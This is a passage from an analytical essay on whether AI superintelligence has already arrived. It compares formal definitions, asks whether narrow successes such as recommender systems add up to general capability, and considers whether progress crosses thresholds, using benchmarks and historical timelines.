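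| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.125 | | 0.6 |

The generalist is mediocre in every environment but scores almost five times as much as the specialist. The specialist can't score more than the weight of its one environment, however good it becomes.

Legg and Hutter made the same point by comparing Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, the learner repeats whatever has brought the most reward in the same situation, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue scores lower because it can only play chess. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so the game has little weight in the score. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

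A recommender would probably score lower still. A program that described how millions of viewers respond to videos would be extremely long, and every 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 10³⁰. This weighting is also a reason to doubt the score, since success at simple puzzles counts far more than success at almost anything people care about. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much better than some learning algorithms. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the list to tasks of present or future human interest. Predicting viewers' responses would then carry more weight, but it would still be one task among many.

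Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that for any environment there is a language that favours it. If some language gave the third environment in the example a weight of 1/2 and the other four a weight of 1/64 each, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.34.

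In principle, a defender of the label claim could choose a language in which TikTok's system scored higher than a generalist. But that language would need short descriptions of TikTok's audience, so it would already have to contain most of the facts about that audience. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple languages, which would exclude such a language, although they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the right one.

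### A column for narrow systems

The definition that best accommodates the label claim comes from another group at Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. From level 2 upwards, it compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In the paper's own example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English.

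| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that follows simple rules | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
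| 3: Expert | Better than 90% | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | Better than 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, none in 2023 |

In Morris and colleagues' table, a narrow system can reach the top performance level. Someone who argues that superintelligence is already here can therefore say that AlphaFold performs at the same level as a superintelligence, and Morris and colleagues would agree. However, they call AlphaFold "Superhuman Narrow AI" and keep the word "superintelligence" for the general column.

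"Levels of AGI" places recommenders below the superhuman level. It gives "consuming most entertainment via a sophisticated recommender system" as an example of using AI as a consultant, a role for which it expects competent or expert narrow AI to be enough. It lists radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks of that role, so on its account a system can be dangerous without being superhuman.

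The contests between people and recommenders support this lower rating. Level 5 means better than everyone, yet some MovieLens members have predicted other people's tastes and their own more accurately than recommenders did. A defender of a level 5 rating could exclude the viewer from the comparison, since nobody else has the same information about the viewer's tastes. Even then, nobody has tested a recommender against the best human judges of other people's taste. DeepMind's forecasts of hurricane tracks have a much better claim to level 5 than any recommendation feed.

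DeepMind's papers don't use "superhuman" consistently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance, while Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue one level below superhuman. Anyone who calls a recommendation feed superhuman therefore has to say which people it outperforms and how reliably.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also grades generality instead of dividing systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, its five degrees depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This scale wouldn't help the label claim, because a recommender would be at or near the bottom. It would suit the accumulation claim better, since a system could move up from one degree to the next.

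Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system in the general column has to master, or how many, except that the share will probably be very high but less than 100%. They do require the ability to learn new skills, which is central to whether a collection of narrow successes can count as general.

### The pocket calculator

If being better than people at one task were enough for superintelligence, a pocket calculator would qualify more easily than a recommender, because it multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than anyone alive. Superintelligence would then have existed in 1965, when Good described his machine as something still to be built.

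People who make the label claim usually choose a more impressive example. *Is superintelligence here already?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues from AlphaZero's results in three games that AI "has already far surpassed our own level of intelligence". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) accepts the facts about chess and draws the opposite conclusion. It expresses great confidence that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. It calls the program godlike from this point of view, then points to what did not happen as a result.

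Morris and colleagues' first principle is to judge systems by what they can do, however they do it, and by that principle a calculator belongs at level 5 of the narrow column. They put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI. A defender might exclude it for the same reason, and ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* explains that a calculator only follows explicitly programmed rules. But SHRDLU also follows rules, and Morris and colleagues count it as AI.

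Another defence is that critics treat arithmetic as trivial only because machines can do it. Legg and Hutter observe that people once saw memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that neither now seems a meaningful test of a machine's intelligence. Perhaps people are coming to dismiss predicting taste in the same way, and will always deny that a machine is intelligent by belittling whatever it has just learned to do. This is a fair complaint about definitions that rest on a few prestigious tasks, such as chess. It doesn't apply to definitions that require virtually all tasks, because arithmetic and chess still count under them, but a machine must master the other tasks too.

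The best reply to the calculator objection is that predicting people matters more than arithmetic. If this means that prediction has greater consequences, it is doubtful, since banks, power stations and aircraft all depend on machine arithmetic. Even if it were true, an important task need not take much intelligence. A smoke alarm does something more important than a chess engine but is no more intelligent. Someone who cares mainly about consequences would do better to defend the influence claim.

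The reply is stronger as the claim that understanding other people is central to human intelligence. Bostrom included social skills in his 1998 definition, and Morris and colleagues want tests of AGI to cover social intelligence and tasks people value in real life. Predicting people would deserve more weight than long multiplication on any reasonable list of abilities.

The pen-and-paper formulas that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954 usually matched or beat experts at making predictions about people. If beating humans at this were enough for superintelligence, the formulas that did so would be superintelligent. A defender could answer that each formula predicts only one thing about a person, whereas a feed's ranking model predicts a dozen or more responses to posts. But the defender would then be conceding that range matters, and those responses are a very small part of what people can predict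 about one another.

### Markets and democracies

The economist Glen Weyl sees superintelligence in markets as well as in corporations and democracies, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025). He thinks a group's intelligence depends both on what each member knows and on what members know about one another's beliefs. If propaganda destroys that shared awareness, even a society of well-informed people can lose the ability to act together.

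Weyl's view conflicts with DeepMind's definition, though both assume that a well-organised group can do things no individual can. Weyl calls such a group superintelligent because it outperforms any one person, whereas Genewein and colleagues call a machine superintelligent only if it outperforms the group. The group they have in mind is roughly a large corporation or a whole field of research, so neither of those can be superintelligent on their definition. On Weyl's view, a machine could be far more capable than any person at everything and still be less capable than superintelligences that have existed for centuries. Neither usage is wrong, but Weyl's claim is about groups, so it isn't evidence that machines have reached superintelligence.

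In 1998, Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he said, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". But a scientist could talk to you on the community's behalf, which weakens the example. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by crediting a group with the best result it could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of any size.

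A company can assign each task to whoever does it best, but a market can't assign tasks to anyone. Stock prices may contain more information than any trader has, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but the market is a narrow predictor because it can't write a letter or diagnose an illness. Corporations and democracies can do a much wider range of tasks, so they are better candidates for superintelligence than a recommendation feed is, if a group can count as an intellect.

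A market also resembles a recommender in that both pool the judgements of many people. If a feed is superintelligent because its pooled judgements beat an individual's, the stock market is too, and has been since long before computers existed. Weyl admires a Taiwanese platform that groups users by viewpoint and promotes posts that people on different sides agree with. Like TikTok, it uses people's responses to decide what others see, but its aim is different, and Weyl is interested in what it does for the community.

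### The definitions compared

Current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, come closer to meeting these definitions than any narrow system does. Genewein and colleagues mention models that have produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They describe such models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)" even for AGI. Recommenders are also not general enough, and they fall much further short.

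Since 1965, the human standard of comparison in these definitions has risen from the cleverest individual to tens of thousands of experts, but the required range of tasks has hardly changed. Recommenders are too narrow to meet either Good's definition or DeepMind's, so excluding them has not required a stricter definition. The agreement between definitions is slightly less impressive than it looks because Shane Legg helped write three of them.

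The table applies each definition to four kinds of system. The last row is the rule that the label claim needs.

| Definition | Human opponent | Range | Calculator | Recommender | AlphaFold | Frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | No | No | No | No |
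| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, domain-specific | Humans | One domain | Yes, if arithmetic is a domain | Unproven | Yes | No, because it isn't confined to one domain |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Individuals and real groups | Every practically important domain | No | No | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | No | No |
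| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts | Virtually all tasks | No | No | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter | None | All computable environments | Very low score | Very low score | Very low score | Probably higher, but nobody can compute it |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | Separate narrow and general columns | Narrow, level 0 | Narrow, about level 2 or 3 | Narrow, level 5 | General, below level 5 |
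| "Better than people at one task" | Unspecified | One task | Yes | Yes, against friends and relatives | Yes | Yes |

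## Can many narrow successes add up to general capability?

Recommenders fail the standard definitions because they do too few things. People who think narrow successes can add up to general capability see this as temporary, because companies keep building systems that beat people at another task. Some writers expect many specialised systems to divide the work among themselves, as the staff of a company do. Others think a single system has already combined new abilities with what computers could do before.

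### A company made of specialists

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea of divided labour in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that superintelligence could be a set of services rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Each service would perform a task for a client and might call on narrower services to do it. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

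The model for combining narrow skills is an ordinary organisation, such as a chemical firm, which hires different people for chemistry, accounts, engineering and customer relations. They can all learn their subjects at the same time, because little of what a chemist knows helps with the accounts. Their managers need only a limited grasp of each field.

A system made of many narrow services has to match each task to the right ones. Drexler suggests describing every task and service by a vector, so that the system can pick the services whose vectors are closest to the task's. X finds candidate posts for a user in much the same way. Drexler cites Alibaba's product recommendations, which cover billions of items and customers, as evidence that the method works at scale. Recommendation technology might therefore contribute to general capability by finding the right services for each task.

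The system must also combine services, not just find them one at a time. A catalogue of 1,000 services contains about 166 million groups of three, and nobody could connect them all in advance. The system must therefore work out which services a new problem needs, in what order, and what each should pass to the next. For problems that no existing service suits, Drexler adds services that build new ones, either by adapting an existing model or by running a whole research project, which takes more resources.

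The argument depends mostly on this last addition. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and writes in the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "Automated service development is general intelligence". A collection without that ability could contain a million superhuman services and still be unable to meet a request that none of them covers. TikTok's feed, Stockfish and AlphaFold, for example, can't together produce a fourth system. So Drexler's model supports the accumulation claim only if one of the successes is the very broad skill of building and coordinating the others.

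Events since 2019 have only partly followed the model. A single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, jobs that one might have expected separate systems to do. Drexler's report describes something similar on a small scale. Researchers built a translation network out of thousands of small sub-networks, with a component that chose a few for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the sub-networks specialised in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. But they learned together on a shared task, alongside the component that selected them, and programs that separate companies built for separate purposes have had no such training.

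### Language on top of a computer

Noah Smith thinks narrow abilities have already added up to superintelligence. In a 2026 Asia Times essay, he notes that computers could calculate and remember far better than people long before the 2020s, but nobody called them intelligent because they could do little else. Language models then added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and reasoning. Smith suggests that this was only the "last mile", and that most of AI's advantage over people may always come from computers' older strengths of speed and memory.

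In Smith's examples, fairly ordinary judgement produces extraordinary results when applied at scale. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes applying 20 techniques to 1,000 open problems to see which ones they solve. Most of those 20,000 attempts would be dull, and people would rather spend months on a few problems that interest them. In biology, researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested 6,000 combinations in each round and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Smith quotes an estimate that a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month, so one round would take that person at least 16 years.

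This argument doesn't involve recommenders. Smith doubts that AI will ever be much better than the most thoughtful people at recommending films or choosing a place for lunch, because people may already be near the best possible performance. He says even Tao talks about films like "a fairly smart normal dude". Contests between people and recommenders only partly support this view. The recommenders' lead was often small, but on MovieLens neither side came close to matching how consistently people rate the same films, so there seems to be room for improvement.

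Smith accepts that AI is still worse than people at some tasks, which means it is not superintelligent under Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's. He replies that people took over the planet from animals despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. That is a good reason to think a machine could be powerful without outperforming people at everything. It is a weaker reason to say superintelligence has arrived, because Smith's own list of what AI would need before it could take control includes permanent autonomy, long-term memory and capable robots.

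History also counts against the idea that narrow successes simply add up. Cunningham's list of tasks at which machines matched the best people runs from arithmetic in 1642 through backgammon in 1979 and chess in 1997 to Go in 2016. These successes accumulated for centuries, but none of the machines could use another's skill unless a programmer connected them. On Smith's account, they became more than a collection of separate skills when one component was broad enough to draw on the rest. Smith and Drexler disagree about what that component looks like, but both of their accounts require one.

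### Skills and the ability to learn them

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, would not count a collection of skills as intelligence, however large it grew. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the task is. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough data or built-in rules, so a high score may mostly reflect what they supplied.

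Suppose two programs play the same ten games equally well, but one needed a million practice rounds for each game and the other needed a hundred. Their lists of skills would be identical. The difference would show only when they had to learn an eleventh game, and Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new tasks like that one.

His own test, ARC-AGI, is meant to measure this directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps very little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the test's home page, sums up the definition as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" A video feed that adjusts to a new viewer after some swipes is only getting more practice at a task it already performs, so it doesn't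 meet this standard.

Drexler's services can meet Chollet's objection if they are good enough at building new services. One could treat the whole collection as a single learner and measure how much data, computing and human help it needs to add a skill. If every addition takes millions of records and a team of engineers, the collection scores badly, even if it already covers most of what people want.

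Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also put learning first in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), but they reject generality as a goal. They argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources usually does better at one task if it doesn't have to spread them over many, and training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each.

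They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because there are unlimited possible skills to check one by one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general, in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true. But a system that could learn to beat people at every human task would have an extremely general ability to learn, whatever we call it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, apart from his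 use of the word "general" and his preference for comparing machines with people.

Learning speed is also ambiguous, because it can be measured by time or by the amount of experience needed. A data centre might master a new game overnight by playing more rounds than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. That is very fast by the clock but slow by Chollet's standard, which counts experience. Under either measure, a recommender's skill at the one task it has already learned doesn't count. Goldfeder and colleagues still favour combining specialists into larger systems, provided that engineers design the coordination rather than assume it will happen.

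### What a total can hide

A defender of the accumulation claim may reply that enough skills would leave no gaps, however the machines acquired them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a way to look for gaps. They define AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 points. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

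| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the scoring method is directly relevant to whether narrow successes can add up to general capability. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all 10 for mathematics, so further successes there would not have raised its total. A recommender would score close to zero because predicting clicks is not one of the listed abilities.

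Developers can work around a gap by adding another component. They make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by having it reread a very long text, such as all the code for a program, each time it answers. They make up for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on jobs that build up weeks of context. Drexler could fairly answer that a search engine is another service, and that people also make up for limited memory by keeping notebooks. The test is whether the combination can do what the missing ability would have done, and it may pass for short jobs but not for long ones.

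Adding up the scores can also hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for being very fast while being unable to remember anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that this scoring uses an ordinary average. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth therefore gets 90%, the same as one that scores 9 out of 10 for everything. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the first system zero and the second 90%.

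The accumulation claim is strongest if abilities add together, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If they multiply, a single missing ability reduces the total to zero, however strong the others are. Reality is probably somewhere in between, because people with severe amnesia can still hold a conversation but couldn't run a company. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide this kind of gap, and they recommend publishing all ten ability scores alongside it.

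None of these measures can replace another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considers the claim that AI systems already are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of human abilities, like the one above, or on efficiency at learning. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the details are open to dispute, but the pattern is unsurprising because counting successes favours a system that has many of them.

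### The prediction task that did lead to broad ability

Language models have gained broad ability from a task that looks narrow. They learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in early models. The training penalty is −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 2 bits for a probability of 1/4 and about 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,000. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

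People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to guess each next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and they ended up between 26% and 32%.

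In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate people's penalty, which was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. This estimate is rougher than the first experiment's result because some players found the scoring hard to follow and people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence. But players in the first experiment weren't used to seeing words cut into pieces, and the gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. It seems safe to conclude that small models beat most people and that large models beat everyone.

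The argument's first premise has held by a wide margin for next-token prediction since about 2019. Yet the small models that beat people at this task were incompetent at nearly everything else, and they wrote less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the odds of every possible one, which makes it useful to know things like how often a rare surname appears. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may beat people because they store more general knowledge than people can, and that a good predictor of the next token may still be a poor planner.

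Broad ability came later, as the models continued to improve at prediction far beyond human level. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model which can't add spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible answers. Its penalty on each of these tokens is about 10 bits. Learning to add would therefore cut its average penalty by only 0.01 bits per token, but a better grasp of grammar or style could never produce that reduction. The same collection contains French translations, chemistry exercises, computer programs and family arguments, and a model that can follow any of these lowers its penalty slightly. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce the penalty further only by learning many harder things.

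A single model can often apply what it learns in one area to another, whereas a thousand separately trained programs would not share what they learned. Cunningham cites research in which GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. It had learned most of its facts in other languages, so it could presumably tell a Catalan reader things that no Catalan speaker knew.

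### From predictor to agent

A model with only this training continues text. When asked a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions, since both occur on the web. Companies therefore train it further, first by paying people to write instructions with good responses and teaching the model to imitate them. Cunningham points out that this is still imitation, and that the model may make less use of what experts wrote, because most of these writers aren't experts.

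The next stage trains the model on people's judgements instead of their examples. People rate the model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. In one experiment that Cunningham describes, readers preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may have had other aims. More recently, companies have also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and have given them tools such as search engines and the ability to run code. An agent is a model that repeatedly proposes a step, carries it out and uses the result to decide what to do next.

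The loop helps answer an objection that LeCun has raised for years. If a model makes a mistake at each token with probability *e*, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the point as a reason to look beyond next-token prediction. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again breaks the second assumption, which is one reason agents can finish work that the formula would rule out.

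Prediction gave today's general-purpose systems most of their knowledge and many of their skills, and later training taught them to apply these to a goal. Older narrow successes then began to add up to general capability, because a language model can use a calculator, a search engine or a chess program when a task requires one, much as Drexler's coordinating services would.

### What lets a prediction task generalise

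Predicting clicks differs from predicting text in ways that more feed data would not change. A feed's recommender has to predict only a dozen or so responses, whereas a language model has to predict the next token in text as varied as recipes, proofs and threats, so it benefits from learning many skills.

New skills must also be able to remove the error that remains once a system has learned the easy patterns. Some understanding of humour or family life would probably help a recommender, but much of the remaining error depends on the viewer's mood or who has just walked into the room, which the records don't include. In text, by contrast, the answer to a sum follows from the words already on the page.

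A predictor's other uses depend on the form of its output. Almost any intellectual task can be written as text with the end missing, such as a question without its answer or a specification without its program. A model that completes text well can therefore attempt tasks that nobody trained it for. By contrast, a prediction that someone has a 7% chance of sharing a clip is useful for little besides ranking clips.

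| Prediction task | What varies | What could reduce the remaining error | Other uses of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next token in varied text | Subject, language, purpose and style | Knowledge and reasoning of many kinds | Answers, plans, programs |
| A viewer's response to a clip | Viewers and clips | More records, and some understanding of people | Choosing advertisements |
| The path of a hurricane | States of the atmosphere | Better weather data and a better model of weather | Planning evacuations |

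These features are inferred from one success, and another task might generalise for different reasons. LeCun and his co-authors have hopes for systems that predict how a compact description of the physical world will change, a task that would be varied but involve no words. The inference still explains why the number of things systems predict better than people is a poor guide to general capability.

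## Is there a threshold, or only a slope?

Superintelligence could develop gradually and still arrive on a particular date. A girl grows without any jumps, yet there is a first day on which she is taller than her mother. A smooth rise in machine ability also crosses any fixed threshold on some date, which depends on where the threshold is. People who think superintelligence comes by degrees often conclude that it has partly arrived already, or that it will never have an arrival date, but neither conclusion follows from smooth progress.

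### One curve and four dates

Suppose there are only four cognitive tasks, and we can measure a machine's performance at each as a ratio to human performance, where 1 is human level. Today the ratios are 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125, and each doubles every year. The table also gives their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product.

| When | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Geometric mean | Definition that comes true |
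|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.125 | Beats people at something |
| Today | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | Beats people on average |
| In three years | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Beats people at everything |
| In five years | 256 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 32 | Four times better at everything |

The machine improves at a steady pace but meets the four definitions at different times over eight years. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still date the arrival of superintelligence eight years apart. The label claim needs only the first definition to be met, while the standard definitions require something closer to the last.

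Even "on average" is ambiguous. The geometric mean rates a machine that is eight times better than people at one task and eight times worse at another as equal to people. The ordinary average of those two ratios, 8 and 1/8, is about 4, because the larger ratio contributes far more to the sum. By the ordinary average of all four tasks, the machine overtook people about 17 months ago.

The date when a machine counts as superintelligent also depends on whether the definition includes cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A machine could therefore meet a definition based on ability alone long before most people could afford to use it.

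Gradual progress isn't necessarily slow, either. If the four ratios doubled every month, the eight years would shrink to eight months and the curve would be just as smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes the researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

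In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. The argument's third premise, that machines beat people at more and more tasks, concerns only the direction.

### Jagged profiles and Kevin Kelly's objection

Real abilities don't all improve at the same rate. Suppose task D doubled only once every four years while the others kept their pace. The geometric mean would still rise by about 75% a year, but the machine would need twelve years to match people at everything. By then it would be more than 30,000 times better than people at task A. This is an extreme case of a jagged profile, high on some tasks and low on others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to have a jagged profile too, and to be superhuman at many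 tasks by the time it reaches the median person's level at most tasks.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but some of its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly sees machines the same way. A calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic and Google has a vast memory, yet we don't call Google superhuman, because we do many other things better.

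Many dimensions can still be combined into one score, as they are in a decathlon. Legg and Hutter did this for all computable environments by giving each a weight and taking the average. But someone must choose the weights, and no fact about the machine determines which are right. If the four tasks, from strongest to weakest, have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the weighted geometric mean is 2, and the machine overtook people a year ago. If the order of the weights is reversed, the mean is 0.5, and people stay ahead for another year.

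A machine that beats people at every task on the list comes out ahead however anyone weights the tasks, so "smarter than humans" means something in that case. The standard definitions come close to requiring this. Kelly's objection therefore weakens claims that AI is superhuman overall more than it weakens definitions that require superiority at virtually everything, although someone must still decide which tasks belong on the list.

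Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because designs involve trade-offs. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no one machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. This is a weaker guide to software, because a language model can run a chess program when a task requires it, while a crane can't add a sewing machine's abilities to its own.

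### How long machines take to pass us

AI has sometimes taken decades to go from "better than a beginner" to "better than anyone". In chess it took about 49 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 1957 a program played at roughly a beginner's level, about 800 on the Elo scale that rates chess players. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person has achieved. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

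An average player is rated about 1500 and a professional about 2200. If programs had improved at an even pace, they would have passed the average player around 1973 and the typical professional around 1990. The date when programs became "better than people at chess" could therefore be any of three, spread over about 33 years, depending on which players are meant.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 until 2017, according to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. AI Impacts also gives more than 30 years for draughts, and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where the end point was only a high professional level.

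Software crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried to name what was in a set of pictures, with five guesses for each. The median person was wrong 19% of the time, while a trained annotator in an earlier study was wrong 5.1% of the time. Software's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, so in three years it went from beating the median untrained person to beating the trained annotator.

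Recent cases look more like image recognition than chess. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel says that wherever AI can practise on problems with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best "within a few years". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

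These durations are not strictly comparable. Millions of people have studied chess for centuries, which widens the gap in skill between beginner and champion, whereas hardly anyone trains to sort pictures into a thousand categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* warns that researchers have tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person. Tasks with clear scores are also the easiest for machines to practise.

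Some measures have no human level to cross. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task would take a person and whether a model can complete it. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the length has recently doubled about every four months. Anthropic reports a length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. People can work on one problem for years, so no number of hours marks the point where a machine overtakes them. The steady doubling weakens Kelly's 2017 complaint that there was no evidence of exponential growth in what AI can do, as opposed to the resources going into it.

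### When AI does the research

A smooth curve can still have a point after which it behaves differently. The best-known reason to expect such a point is Good's feedback argument, in which AI becomes able to do the research that improves AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this feedback using the returns to software research, or *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

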